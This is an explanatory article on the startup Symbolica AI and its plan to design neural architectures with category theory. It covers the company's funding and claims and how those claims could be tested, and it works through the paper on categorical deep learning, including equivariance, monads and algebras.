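# Symbolica AI and its attempt to build reasoning models with category theory

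## What is Symbolica, and what did it set out to replace?

Symbolica AI is an artificial-intelligence startup in San Francisco. George Morgan, a former Tesla engineer, founded it in 2022 and was its chief executive when it launched publicly in April 2024. At the time, it planned to use category theory, a branch of pure mathematics, to design models that would outperform the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and its rivals. In 2026 the company offers Agentica, software for building agents (language models that run in a loop, taking actions and using the results to choose the next one). Agentica depends on the kind of model Symbolica set out to replace. It runs on other companies' models, which Symbolica's *Introducing Agentica* (2026) calls "the latest off-the-shelf models". An earlier page with the same title, from December 2025, listed GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 4.

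Symbolica has not withdrawn the older plan. In January 2026 it still blamed the architecture that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini share for their cost and their tendency to make things up, on its home page, *Building Reasoning Machines*. Its research page, *Neural + Symbolic*, describes work on a "proprietary non-LLM categorical architecture" that would write provably correct programs. The company concedes there that it has not solved this problem and that "success is not guaranteed", and it refers readers to Agentica for the first steps. All five posts on the Symbolica blog from December 2025 to late March 2026 are about Agentica.

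### Founding and funding

Morgan started at Tesla as an intern, stayed four years and became a senior engineer on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. Goldman (2024) reported in *Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer who quit*, a profile for Fortune, that he watched Elon Musk and Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, try to improve the system's driving with bigger models, more data and more computing power. He told her they "cranked the scale knob". Morgan thought more of the effort should go into the design of the models. He argued for this, especially with Karpathy, lost, and left in 2022. This is Morgan's account of the dispute, and the profile includes no reply from Musk or Karpathy.

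By April 2024 he led a team of 16, including several mathematicians with doctorates. VentureBeat reported that others had come from Tesla, the brain-implant company Neuralink and the machine-learning firm ClearML. It also reported that Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the mathematics program Mathematica, was an adviser.

News stories of 9 April 2024 disagree about how much Symbolica raised. Tong's Reuters story, *Symbolica raises $31 million to develop AI systems to compete with OpenAI*, gave $31 million for the Series A, the first large round after a startup's seed money. VentureBeat gave $33 million for the seed round and Series A together, and Goldman wrote of a "$33 million Series A". Two days later, Symbolica's research leads, Bruno Gavranović and Paul Lessard, commented on *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists*, a blog post in which the mathematician John Baez (2024) had shared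 the company's job advertisements. They gave $2 million for the seed round and $31 million for the later round, so Goldman's Series A figure is the total for both. They also corrected the account of how the seed money was used. Goldman wrote that Khosla had funded a test of category theory, but Gavranović and Lessard said the company first worked on a different approach and took up category theory only about five months before the launch.

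Khosla Ventures led the funding. Its founder, Vinod Khosla, had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019. Every list of the other investors includes General Catalyst, Abstract Ventures and Buckley Ventures. Goldman and VentureBeat also name Day One Ventures, but Tong's story and a recent Symbolica job advertisement, *AI Agent Engineer*, do not. The company did not disclose its valuation. The investment is weak evidence that the technical approach is sound, because Khosla told Goldman that he did not understand the mathematical paper behind the company and was relying on the quality of the people the idea attracted. He gave the company a "reasonably good shot" and guessed that he had backed 40 to 50 AI companies since 2012.

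Ben Ruijl of Ruijl Research founded an unrelated computer-algebra package that is also called Symbolica. The job site Simplify's profile *Symbolica AI* mistakenly credits the startup with a 1.40-fold speedup in symbolic integration, a figure from the release notes for version 2.2 of Ruijl's package.

### Neural networks and the transformer

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. Anything it handles, a sentence or a photograph, has to become numbers first. The function consists of many small units, and each unit does the same kind of sum: it multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number, and applies a simple fixed rule to the total. A common rule replaces negative totals with zero. For a unit with two inputs this gives

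output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

With weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, an added number b = 0.5 and inputs 3 and 4, the total is 6 − 4 + 0.5, so the output is 2.5. If b were −3 instead, the total would be −1 and the output would be zero. The numbers w₁, w₂ and b are the unit's parameters, though many writers call all of them weights. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A layer of 1,000 units, each with 1,000 inputs, has 1,001,000 parameters.

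These values start out random, and a process called training adjusts them automatically. The network produces outputs for a batch of examples, a formula measures how wrong they are, and calculus gives, for each parameter, the direction in which a small change would reduce the error. A computer makes all these changes at once, then repeats the procedure many times with new batches.

Training does not change a network's architecture, the fixed plan of which operations it performs, in what order, and where its adjustable numbers, or weights, sit. A designer can build knowledge about the task into that plan before training begins. For example, every unit in a layer that processes images can be made to use the same nine weights, each on its own small patch of the image. The layer then has nine weights to learn where it might have had a million, and whatever it learns about an edge in one corner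 also applies in the others. Morgan asked Tesla whether more of this kind of design could achieve some of what the company was trying to achieve through sheer size.

The transformer is the architecture behind most large language models. Suppose that one of them has to continue the words "The keys to the old cupboard". It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. Then comes the operation that sets the transformer apart, attention. For the word "cupboard", the model computes a score for every word so far, including "cupboard" itself. Each score comes from two lists of numbers, one for each word in the pair, which the model multiplies entry by entry and adds up. It converts the six scores into shares a₁ to a₆, none of them negative, which sum to one. The new list of numbers for "cupboard" is the mixture

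a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₆v₆,

where v₁ to v₆ are lists that the model has computed from the six words. If "keys" gets a large share, the information that the subject is plural reaches the end of the phrase, where the model needs it. A small ordinary network then processes each position separately, and the whole sequence of steps repeats, layer after layer. From the last position the model finally computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Are" and "were" should come out well ahead of "is". The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

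Predicting the next word is a training task, and engineers can train a transformer on other tasks or train another architecture on this one. Popular accounts tend to merge the architecture with the task. *Early OpenAI investor bets on alternative Sam Altman's approach to AI* (Albergotti, 2024), for example, says that the transformer "tells the model to predict the next word". Symbolica hoped to change both the architecture and the training task. Besides the work on category theory, Gavranović and Lessard mentioned a text model that did not generate its output one token at a time.

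Albergotti also attributes hallucinations, the fluent false statements of language models, to the lack of anything in the transformer about the deeper meaning of words. The transformer's design has no component for truth or logic, but a model could still learn one in training, because being able to follow a proof helps it predict the last line. Morgan's main disagreement with the large laboratories was over how much reasoning a network can learn this way and how much a designer has to build in.

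### Scaling, and why people object to it

Scaling means improving models by using more parameters, data and computing power while changing the architecture little. The case for it was mostly empirical. Albergotti writes that earlier kinds of network stopped improving beyond a certain size but transformers did not, which is why Microsoft and others were spending tens of billions of dollars betting that transformers would keep improving. He quotes a podcast in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, granted that some modification of the transformer might use computing power more efficiently. Sutskever thought efficiency was the right question because he believed the transformer could succeed without such a modification.

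A reader of Baez's blog mocked Morgan's complaint that deep learning could not "scale to infinity and solve all problems", pointing out that nothing in the real world scales to infinity. Gavranović replied with a more precise version of the complaint, based on sample complexity, which is the number of examples an architecture needs to learn a task. This number depends on the kind of task. He cited work in which transformers learn some regularities, such as symmetries, from data, and work in which they fail to learn others. His main example of failure was structured recursion, where a procedure computes its answer for a whole from its answers for the parts. For instance, the length of a list is one plus the length of the list without its first item. His objection is narrower than Morgan's and can be tested. If a model fails at recursion because of its architecture, more data may be a poor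 remedy, but the argument doesn't rule out that it would be enough. Gavranović was also describing transformers from early 2024 and before.

A second objection concerns interpretability, the degree to which people can find out what a model has learned and why it gives a particular output. A network's owners write its architecture and can print out every parameter, but training sets the parameters' values solely to reduce error. A trained network typically spreads a concept such as "plural" or "Paris" over many parameters, each of which also contributes to many other outputs, so reading the parameters explains very little. Critics call such models black boxes for this reason. Researchers can recover some of what a network has learned, though it takes a lot of work after training, so Morgan's claim to VentureBeat that once a model is trained "you have no idea what's going on inside it" is too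 strong.

### Symbolic AI and category theory

Symbolic AI, an older tradition, has the opposite strengths. Data Phoenix's *Symbolica AI is developing a toolkit to provide an alternative* describes it as representing knowledge with symbols and transforming them by rules. A programmer might enter the rule that if X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z. Given the facts that Ruth is a parent of Tom and Tom is a parent of Ada, the program concludes that Ruth is Ada's grandparent. It will never get this wrong, and it can list the steps that led to the answer. But somebody has to write the rules, and nobody has managed to write rules that recognise a cat in a photograph or cope with everything people put in an email. In its job advertisement, Symbolica calls symbolic systems "reliable but brittle" and neural ones "flexible but unpredictable", and presents its work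 as a bridge between the two.

Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence, the vast majority said no, and most thought a heavy dose of symbolic AI would be necessary. That is an opinion about a distant goal, and it doesn't particularly support Symbolica's approach. In *Category Theory / Type Theory / Machine Learning research posts at Symbolica*, Dominic Verity (2024) told fellow researchers on the company's behalf that its models would learn the algebraic structure in their data, using a logic that people could interpret and verify. The company did not propose to go back to handwritten rules.

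Category theory was meant to supply the language for this. It studies things through the arrows between them and through composition, which means following one arrow with another. For example, if one currency desk changes pounds into euros and a second changes euros into yen, using the first and then the second amounts to exchanging pounds for yen. Knowing this doesn't require a theory of what money is.

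A category is a collection of objects and arrows between them. Any arrow f from A to B and arrow g from B to C must combine into an arrow g∘f from A to C. When three arrows follow one another, combining either adjacent pair first must give the same result, so h∘(g∘f) = (h∘g)∘f. Every object must also have an arrow to itself that leaves any arrow it is combined with unchanged. The layers of a neural network fit this description because each is a function whose output becomes the input of the next.

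The laws are so weak that an enormous range of mathematics satisfies them, and an engineer can learn almost nothing from them alone. Equations that hold only in particular cases are more useful. For example, a third desk at the airport might change pounds directly into yen, and this may or may not pay out the same amount as going through euros. A designer could in principle impose a similar equation on a network before training, by requiring two routes through it to agree. Category theory gives the designer a precise way to write that condition down, but the designer still has to know which conditions the task obeys. Albergotti's gloss that category theory can turn real-world concepts into formulas therefore overstates what the mathematics does here.

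## What did the company promise in 2024?

In his interviews for the April 2024 launch, Morgan made five claims that went well beyond offering a precise way to write down design conditions. He said that a general mathematical method would produce architectures to order, and that models built on them would outperform the transformer. Knowing the architecture would make the models interpretable, and building in structure from the start would reduce the data and computing power they needed. Formal descriptions of the models would also help governments regulate them. These claims can be checked separately, since some could be true and others false. For instance, a network might learn from very little data and still not be interpretable.

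### Alchemy and chemistry

All five claims grew out of Morgan's complaint that engineers chose architectures by what he called alchemy. He told Goldman that a laboratory hires some people, who fill a cauldron, "throw in a frog" and stir. He told VentureBeat that nobody would try to invent Tylenol by mixing random substances, and that a chemist would think about receptors in the body and how molecules act on them. He said that AI had no comparable discipline "in any capacity".

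The promise rests on the argument that engineers choose architectures by trial and error because they have no theory for working out beforehand which one suits a task. When an architecture fails, they can't tell what to change, so they make it bigger. A good theory would rule out most candidates before anyone trained a network and let engineers derive a design from the task's requirements.

Sutskever described the field's habits similarly in November 2025, when he told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that researchers used to "just tinker with stuff" and look for interesting results. But he said that scaling then gave companies a reliable recipe, and so a low-risk way to invest. Patel compared the way a model's error depends on its size, data and computing power to a law of physics. Such a regularity explains little, and it predicts a model's error better than it predicts the model's abilities.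 Still, alchemists had nothing like it, and Morgan went too far when he told Albergotti that the large companies were investing on speculation.

He also exaggerated the lack of theory. The paper Symbolica had just written with Google DeepMind researchers extended geometric deep learning, an existing mathematical account of architectures. Tylenol is an awkward example too, because doctors were giving patients its active ingredient, paracetamol, in the nineteenth century, and pharmacologists still argue about how it works.

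### Architectures to order

Morgan told Albergotti that people would no longer have to describe an architecture, only "the constraints of what they want". Symbolica could then build an architecture that met those constraints, he said, "and we know it's going to work".

"Work" could mean two things here. Suppose a hospital wants a network that estimates a patient's risk of a fall from a list of medicines, and the order of the list should make no difference. A designer can have the network apply the same function h to every medicine, add up the results and apply a second function g to the total:

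risk = g(h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ)).

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the estimate doesn't either, whatever parameters training produces. A designer can prove before training starts that a network will obey a constraint like this one. Someone still has to test whether the estimates are accurate, because that depends on the data, on how well training goes and on whether the hospital asked for the right constraints.

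To confirm the claim, Symbolica would need to take constraints from outsiders for several unrelated tasks and use the same procedure to derive an architecture for each. These architectures would have to outperform the ones a good engineer would have picked without the theory. Rewriting known architectures in the language of category theory would be much weaker evidence, because engineers found those architectures by other means. The method also needs a step that turns a list of constraints into a design. Albergotti reported that Morgan expected AI to do this, but did not report how it would.

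### Better than the transformer

Morgan told Goldman, "We're going to be building an entire class of models that outperform the transformer," and said he was "exceedingly confident" it would work. He made a narrower claim to Albergotti, that each small model would beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known large model, at one specific task.

Beating GPT-4 at one task would prove little about architecture. A small transformer trained only on that task might also beat GPT-4, and its advantage would come from specialisation. A fair test would train a specialised transformer and a Symbolica model on the same data with the same computing power, and give equally skilled engineers time to tune each. It would also repeat the comparison at several sizes, because an advantage in small models can disappear in large ones. Since Morgan promised a whole class of models, the result would have to hold for a range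 of tasks.

Sutskever's defence of the transformer, which Albergotti printed beside Morgan's case, suggests that such a test should measure efficiency. Symbolica could then succeed if its models did the same work as transformers with substantially fewer resources, even if they could do nothing new. Sutskever also spoke of "one big uniform architecture" underlying intelligence, and compared it to the similar brain structure of humans and other animals. If he was right, designing a new architecture for every customer would be wasted effort.

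### Less data and less computing power

Morgan expected savings because a network does not have to learn what its designer has already built in. Gavranović's measure of this was sample complexity, the number of examples a network needs to reach a given accuracy. If a transformer needs 100,000 examples to get 95% of new problems right and a structured network needs 10,000, the structure has reduced the data needed by a factor of ten.

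The saving could be even larger for tasks that involve recursion. Discussing his doctoral thesis on a forum for category theorists, Gavranović started from the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a wide enough network can approximate any function in a very broad class. This is like filling the area under a curve with narrow rectangles. The rectangles can follow the curve closely where there are plenty of examples, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a close fit where there are none. A recursive procedure can run for any number of steps, so a finite set of examples always leaves some lengths out. According to Gavranović, transformers learn such procedures for perhaps 10 or 20 steps and eventually fail.

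Researchers could test his account by training both kinds of network on problems of up to 20 steps and then giving them problems of 100 steps. If the structured network succeeded and the transformer kept failing no matter how many short examples it had seen, that would be strong evidence for building the structure in.

McKay, in *Symbolica Raises $31M to Redesign AI with Structured Reasoning*, also reported a promise of "order-of-magnitude improvements in inference speed", which means producing answers roughly ten times as fast. Customers would care about this because speed affects the cost of running a model. Checking the promise would require timing Symbolica's model and a comparison model on the same chip at equal accuracy. A model that needs less data is not necessarily faster, because it can learn from few examples and still use operations that chips perform slowly.

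### Interpretability and regulation

Morgan told VentureBeat that anyone who can describe an architecture can describe what it is learning, and called this "a one-way ticket to interpretability". But two networks with the same architecture can learn different things from different data. The description of the hospital's network shows that it can't have learned anything from the order of the medicines, but not which medicines it treats as dangerous.

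In a convincing test of Morgan's claim, one group of researchers would get a trained Symbolica model with its formal description, and another group would get an equally accurate transformer with the best tools for studying it. Both groups would have to predict their model's answers to unusual inputs, or find a deliberately planted fault. If Morgan is right, the first group should do clearly better.

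He also expected regulators to benefit from the company's "extremely formal, precise definition" of how to understand a model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond Transformers* (2024), this would matter most for audits and in industries such as healthcare and finance. Regulators could sometimes use a formal guarantee without understanding the rest of the network. For example, they might require that changing only an applicant's sex never changes a bank's loan decision. A designer can guarantee this by leaving sex out of the inputs, but the bank's model could still infer it from a first name or an occupation and discriminate.

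To confirm the claim, an independent auditor would therefore have to verify a property of a trained model for every possible input, and a regulator would have to agree that the property captures what the law forbids. Category theory might help the auditor, but the regulator's judgement is a legal one, and nobody has a formal definition of a requirement such as "do not mislead customers" that an auditor could verify.

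### The business plan

Symbolica planned to sell mainly architectures, each designed to a customer's constraints, on which the customer would train its own model. Morgan told VentureBeat, "We're not building a model," although he did intend to sell one. Albergotti called selling architectures an entirely new concept and pointed out that Google had published the transformer for anyone to use. SiliconANGLE also reported plans for a toolkit for constructing models.

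The models would be small and specialised. Morgan saw no sense in training one model to be good at everything when a company could train many smaller ones for less money. Tong described Symbolica as a competitor to OpenAI that would develop foundation models, which are large and general-purpose, while Albergotti wrote that it was not a direct competitor. Albergotti's description fits the plan for custom architectures better, but Symbolica's first product, a coding assistant, would have competed with general models that already wrote code. Morgan told Tong that the assistant would not launch until early 2025 because the company still had to hire people and train its model.

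The company's website at the time, quoted by a member of the forum LessWrong in the discussion *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*, named writing code and proving theorems as commercially valuable tasks in formal languages. These tasks suit a structured model unusually well. A programming language has an exact grammar, programs consist of nested parts, and a computer can run the result to see whether it works. Albergotti thought there was a big market among businesses, which want narrow and totally reliable systems. But the plan depended on Symbolica's customers stating their constraints with something like the precision of a programming language, which a business that wants a model to answer customer emails may be unable to do.

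### Why Khosla invested

Khosla told Goldman that he loved "people coming from left field" and that Symbolica had a very innovative approach to making smaller models that reason more like people. Goldman contrasted the investment with Khosla's earlier one in OpenAI, which already had a large and proven team. At Symbolica, Khosla was betting on Morgan. He was satisfied with what Morgan had done with the seed money, and he trusted the researchers on the mathematics because he could not follow the paper.

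In their comment on Baez's post, Gavranović and Lessard also named progress in the category theory research and the separate text model as "key signals" that led to the larger round. They gave no measurements, so outsiders could not judge how good these technical results were. Christopher Kauffman, a partner at General Catalyst, gave Tong the more general reason that the whole industry was struggling with the cost and reliability of transformers.

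Khosla could invest without thinking success was likely. An investment with a one in ten chance of returning 30 times the money, and otherwise nothing, returns three times the money on average. An investor with dozens of such bets can do very well even if most of them fail. Khosla said his willingness to fail allowed him to succeed, and gave OpenAI as an example of a reasonable shot that had paid off. He still believed in OpenAI's large language models, and had money invested on both sides of Morgan's argument.

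### Doubts at the launch

Much of the press coverage was favourable, but little of it involved an independent check. VentureBeat wrote that AI researchers were increasingly validating Symbolica's approach, citing a paper Symbolica had helped to write. McKay's article cites the same paper and ends with the same quotation from Morgan and almost the same closing sentence, so the two articles are hardly separate assessments.

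Albergotti was more careful, writing that he had not seen the technology and could not vouch for it. In the newsletter that carried the story, Albergotti (2024) also disclosed that a public relations firm had pitched him the story, that he had been "a bit skeptical", and that he had no idea whether the company would succeed. He paid attention partly because Khosla had invested, and Khosla was relying partly on the researchers' judgement.

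Morgan Rogers expressed dismay on the category theorists' forum at Khosla's admission about the paper, and feared that hype would leave the field stranded. Gavranović called the concern justified. He said it was easy to overpromise and that he was trying to keep the company grounded.

When Kimmey (2024), in *Discussion*, asked the same forum about business uses of category theory, Baez replied that the paper was "a sketch of a plan" and that nobody could read it and quickly apply it to machine learning. He expected Symbolica to need at least a year or two, perhaps longer, to produce commercially applicable results, but Morgan's date for the coding assistant was less than a year away. Baez himself had spent about 14 years applying category theory to modelling, and the project took off only after about ten years, when he began working with epidemiologists and computer scientists.

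One commenter on LessWrong, who did not claim to know Symbolica's methods, bet against any particular commercial success because of the general record of such attempts. The commenter cited the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods which exploit growing computing power, chiefly learning and search, have tended to beat methods that build in human knowledge. Another commenter replied that Symbolica's models would also learn, so the lesson might not count against them as long as they improved with more computing power. That reply is fair, but Symbolica still has to show that they would, because badly chosen structure can hold back a large network even if it helps a small one. A further objection was that structured approaches have a poor record on tasks with messy boundaries, where ordinary neural networks do well.

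Sutskever has since moved some way towards Morgan's view of scaling. In the 2025 interview he dated the "age of scaling" to roughly 2020 to 2025 and said he did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He thought models generalise dramatically worse than people do and the field had to go back to research. But the improvement he discussed with Patel was a change to training that can be made without replacing the transformer. It would give a model a signal about how well it is doing partway through a task, instead of only at the end.

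## How can category theory state what a neural network must do?

The mathematics behind Morgan's promises is in a paper that six researchers posted online in February 2024, two months before the launch. *Position* (Gavranović, Lessard et al., 2024) proposes category theory as a single language for specifying and studying neural architectures, and calls the programme categorical deep learning. Gavranović (also at the University of Edinburgh) and Lessard were at Symbolica. Andrew Dudzik, Tamara von Glehn, João Araújo and Petar Veličković (also at the University of Cambridge) were at Google DeepMind, a large laboratory of the kind Morgan was criticising.

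The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published the work later that year as a position paper. ICML asked reviewers of position papers mainly whether a submission presented a compelling perspective that deserved more attention, and told them they need not agree with it. Authors still had to give reasons and evidence, but ICML emphasized original research and novel results only in its main track. The paper contains definitions, worked examples and a few proofs, but no experiments with trained networks. Its acceptance supports Symbolica's approach less than VentureBeat's story implied. The six also widened the title from a theory "of architectures" in the preprint to one "of all architectures" in the published version, but they derive fewer than a dozen kinds and mention the transformer's attention only in passing.

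### Two ways to describe a network

Gavranović and colleagues complain that researchers describe a network either by the constraints it must satisfy or by the operations a computer performs to run it. For the hospital's network, the constraint is that the order of the medicines makes no difference, and the operations are those in the formula with g and h. Moving between the two descriptions is easy here because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. For most constraints, no suitable operation is obvious, and reading a large network's code seldom reveals which constraints it satisfies.

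With standard tools such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, engineers build a network by specifying its operations. These tools automatically compute the derivatives needed for training and can check that one step's output has the right size for the next, but they offer no simple way to specify a constraint or control whether the network meets it. Geometric deep learning starts from the constraints and solves equations to find operations that satisfy them. Engineers have good software for this where the solutions are already known, such as for networks whose inputs may come in any order or molecules that may be rotated in space. In other cases, they can write down the constraint and still not know how to build the layer. Gavranović and colleagues say that existing theories lack a "coherent bridge" between the constraints and the operations, and they want category theory to supply it.

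### Symmetry and the two-pixel layer

*Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), by Bronstein, Bruna, Cohen and Veličković, takes its constraints from symmetry. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some property of an object unchanged. A cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the photograph, and many properties of a molecule don't depend on its orientation. The designer has to decide which transformations are symmetries of the task. A network that processes tissue slides should treat mirror images alike because a slide can go under the microscope either way up, but a network that processes road signs should not, because a mirrored sign may mean something else.

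The symmetries of a thing form a group, which means they satisfy four rules. Doing one symmetry after another gives a symmetry. Combining three in a given order gives the same result whichever adjacent pair is combined first. One symmetry does nothing, and every symmetry has an inverse that undoes it. The smallest interesting group has two members: e, which does nothing, and s, which swaps two things. Swapping twice restores the original order, so ss = e.

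A group only records how its members combine. To use it on data, a designer also needs an action, which specifies what each member does to each piece of data. Take an image with just two pixels, whose brightnesses are x₁ and x₂. The obvious action of the swap group is

e·(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂) and s·(x₁, x₂) = (x₂, x₁).

An action has to respect how the group's elements combine, so applying h and then g must give the same result as applying gh: g·(h·x) = (gh)·x.

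A function f is invariant if transforming its input leaves the output alone, f(g·x) = f(x). It is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way:

f(g·x) = g·f(x).

A network that labels an image "cat" or "dog" should be invariant to shifts. A network that marks the cat's pixels should be equivariant, because the marked region has to move with the cat. Bronstein and his co-authors explain that even a network that classifies images usually has equivariant layers, followed by a final step that pools the whole image and makes the answer invariant.

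Gavranović and colleagues work out what equivariance requires of a very small layer. It takes two pixels and returns two, with four parameters and, for simplicity, no added numbers and no rule for negative totals:

f(x₁, x₂) = (ax₁ + bx₂, cx₁ + dx₂).

Swapping the pixels and then applying the layer gives (bx₁ + ax₂, dx₁ + cx₂). Applying the layer and then swapping its outputs gives (cx₁ + dx₂, ax₁ + bx₂). The two results must agree for every image. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first entries agree only if b = c. With x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, they agree only if a = d. The second entries give the same two conditions, so the layer has two free parameters instead of four.

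| Parameters | Output for (3, 5) | Output for (5, 3) | Does swapping the input swap the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 1, c = 1, d = 2 | (11, 13) | (13, 11) | Yes |
| a = 2, b = 1, c = 0, d = 2 | (11, 10) | (13, 6) | No |

Weight tying means using one parameter in several places. Training can still give a and b any values without breaking the symmetry. A layer with four free parameters would have to learn from examples that a should equal d and b should equal c, and might learn this only approximately.

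The same argument works for larger images. If k pixels form a ring and the symmetries are the shifts around it, k² parameters become k, and each output uses the same weights as its neighbour, moved along by one place. This is a convolutional layer, the usual building block of image-processing networks. For a ring of 1,000 pixels, the symmetry reduces a million parameters to 1,000. Reducing the layer to only nine weights requires an assumption that does not follow from the symmetry, that each output needs only a small patch of the image.

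A network is equivariant if every step in it is. When f and f′ are both equivariant, f′(f(g·x)) = f′(g·f(x)) = g·f′(f(x)), so applying f and then f′ is equivariant too. The rule that replaces negative totals with zero is also equivariant here, because it treats both pixels the same way.

Attention is another case. If every word can draw on every other word and nothing marks their positions, shuffling the words shuffles attention's outputs in the same way. (Word order matters in language, so engineers add position information.) So the older theory already covered the central operation of the architecture Symbolica wanted to replace.

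### From categories to algebras

Deriving the equation f(g·x) = g·f(x) from category theory requires extra definitions. These are worth learning only if they also give useful conditions unrelated to symmetry.

A **category** consists of objects and arrows that compose, with a do-nothing arrow for every object. In the category Set, the objects are sets and the arrows are functions. For example, the set of all two-pixel images is an object, and a two-pixel layer is an arrow from that object to itself. A group is also a category, with one object and the group's members as arrows. The swap group has the arrows e and s.

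A **functor** F maps one category to another, or to itself. It assigns an object F(X) to every object X, and an arrow F(u) from F(X) to F(Y) to every arrow u from X to Y. It must send do-nothing arrows to do-nothing arrows, and F(v∘u) must equal F(v)∘F(u). For example, every group G gives a functor from Set to itself, written G × −. It sends a set X to the set of all pairs (g, x), with g from G and x from X. One can think of (s, x) as the image x with a note attached that reads "swap", an instruction not yet carried out. The functor sends a function u to the function that applies u to the image and leaves the note alone, so (g, x) becomes (g, u(x)).

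**Natural transformation.** Given two functors F and H between the same categories, a natural transformation t supplies an arrow t_X from F(X) to H(X) for every object X. For every arrow u from X to Y, two routes must agree:

t_Y ∘ F(u) = H(u) ∘ t_X.

For example, let F leave everything as it is and let H be G × −. Let t attach the note "do nothing" to each image, so x becomes (e, x). Attaching the note and changing the image with u give (e, u(x)) in either order. If t instead attached "swap" to images with a brighter left pixel and "do nothing" to the rest, it would not be natural, because u might change which pixel is brighter. A natural transformation has to work the same way whatever the data contain.

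A **monad** is a functor M from a category to itself, together with two natural transformations. The unit η goes from X to M(X), and the multiplication μ goes from M(M(X)) to M(X). When M is G × −, the unit attaches the identity element e, turning x into (e, x), and the multiplication merges two group elements into one, turning (g, (h, x)) into (gh, x). Attaching e outside or inside an existing element g and then merging must leave g unchanged, so eg = g and ge = g. Merging three elements must give the same result whichever adjacent pair is merged first, so (gh)k = g(hk). These equations hold in every group, and none of them involves inverses.

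Monads also occur in settings unrelated to symmetry. Perrone, in *Notes on Category Theory with examples from basic mathematics* (2019), works through one that sends a set to the set of its subsets. Its unit sends x to {x}, and its multiplication takes a union, so {{x, y}, {y, z}, {}} becomes {x, y, z}.

**Algebra for a monad.** The monad G × − attaches and merges notes, but carrying them out requires an algebra, which is an object A with an arrow r from M(A) to A. Here r takes an image with a note and returns the image produced by following the note, so r(g, x) = g·x. The empty note must have no effect, r(e, x) = x, and following two notes in turn must give the same result as following the merged note, r(g, r(h, x)) = r(gh, x). These are the laws of a group action. *Actegories for the Working Amthematician* (Capucci and Gavranović, 2022) gives a more general version of this correspondence.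 The second law would fail if, for example, r followed the note s by making both pixels one unit brighter. Following s twice would make them two units brighter, but the merged note is ss = e, which must leave the image unchanged.

**Homomorphism of algebras.** A homomorphism from an algebra (A, r) to an algebra (B, q) is an arrow f from A to B that satisfies

f ∘ r = q ∘ M(f).

### Recovering the equation

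Let r and q both carry out notes, r on the layer's input and q on its output. Start with an image and a note, (g, x). On the left of the condition, r carries out the note and gives g·x, and the layer turns this into f(g·x). On the right, M(f) applies the layer to the image and leaves the note attached, which gives (g, f(x)). Then q carries out the note on the layer's output and gives g·f(x). The two sides are equal for every note and every image exactly when

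f(g·x) = g·f(x).

Suppose a = d = 2 and b = c = 1, and the input is the image (3, 5) with the note s. On the left side, the swap turns the image into (5, 3), and the layer then returns (13, 11). On the right side, the layer first returns (11, 13), and the swap turns that into (13, 11).

The same definition covers invariance. If q discards the note, so that q(g, y) = y, the condition becomes f(g·x) = f(x). For the two-pixel layer, this requires a = b and c = d, so each output must be a multiple of x₁ + x₂. The hospital's network also uses a sum, so its output does not depend on the order of the medicines.

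None of this was new in 2024. *Introduction to Categories and Categorical Logic* (2011) gives group actions as an example of functors, with equivariant functions as the natural transformations between them. Gavranović and colleagues note that, for actions, their definition is the same as one that de Haan, Cohen and Welling applied to neural networks in 2020.

The restatement also doesn't make layers easier to find. To get from the condition to a layer, Gavranović and colleagues move from Set to a category whose arrows are linear maps, write the layer as a grid of numbers and solve the same equations for a, b, c and d. Calling the layer a homomorphism doesn't make these equations easier to solve, although part of the researchers' complaint about geometric deep learning was that such equations can be difficult. The value of this half of the theory depends on whether it can express constraints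 that groups cannot.

### What groups leave out

Every member of a group has an inverse, so Gavranović and colleagues argue that groups can't describe much of what computers do. Algorithms often discard information. For example, if a route planner finds two ways to reach a town, one taking 20 minutes and the other 30, it keeps the smaller number, and nobody can recover the 30 from the 20. Taking the minimum therefore can't be a member of a group, although a network for finding routes ought to perform steps like it.

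The definitions still work without inverses. Mathematicians call a collection that satisfies the other group laws a monoid, and every monoid gives a monad of notes in the same way as a group. Suppose we replace the swap with an operation p that blanks the right pixel, p·(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0). Blanking twice is the same as blanking once, so pp = p. No operation can restore the lost brightness for every image, so p has no inverse. A linear layer is a homomorphism if f(p·x) = p·f(x). Blanking first and then applying the layer gives (ax₁, cx₁), while applying the layer first and then blanking gives (ax₁ + bx₂, 0). These agree on every image only if b and c are both zero. With a = 2 and d = 7, the layer turns the image (3, 5) into (6, 35), and blanking then gives (6, 0). Blanking first gives (3, 0), which the layer also turns into (6, 0). The condition again removes two of the four parameters, this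 time by setting them to zero.

The route planner's minimum fits a different monad, which sends a set to the set of its finite subsets. The paper includes this monad in an appendix. An algebra for it reduces any finite set to a single value, and one example takes the minimum of a set of travel times, with infinity as the value for the empty set. For two times x and y, a homomorphism has to satisfy

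f(min(x, y)) = min(f(x), f(y)).

Suppose two times for 10 kilometres are 20 and 30 minutes. Converting minutes into seconds preserves the choice of the shorter time, because the answer is 1,200 seconds whether one chooses before or after the conversion. Converting the times into average speeds does not preserve it, because the shorter time corresponds to 30 kilometres per hour and the smaller speed is 20. This condition specifies precisely what a network should do, but Gavranović and colleagues do not derive a layer from it, so an engineer would still have to find operations that satisfy it.

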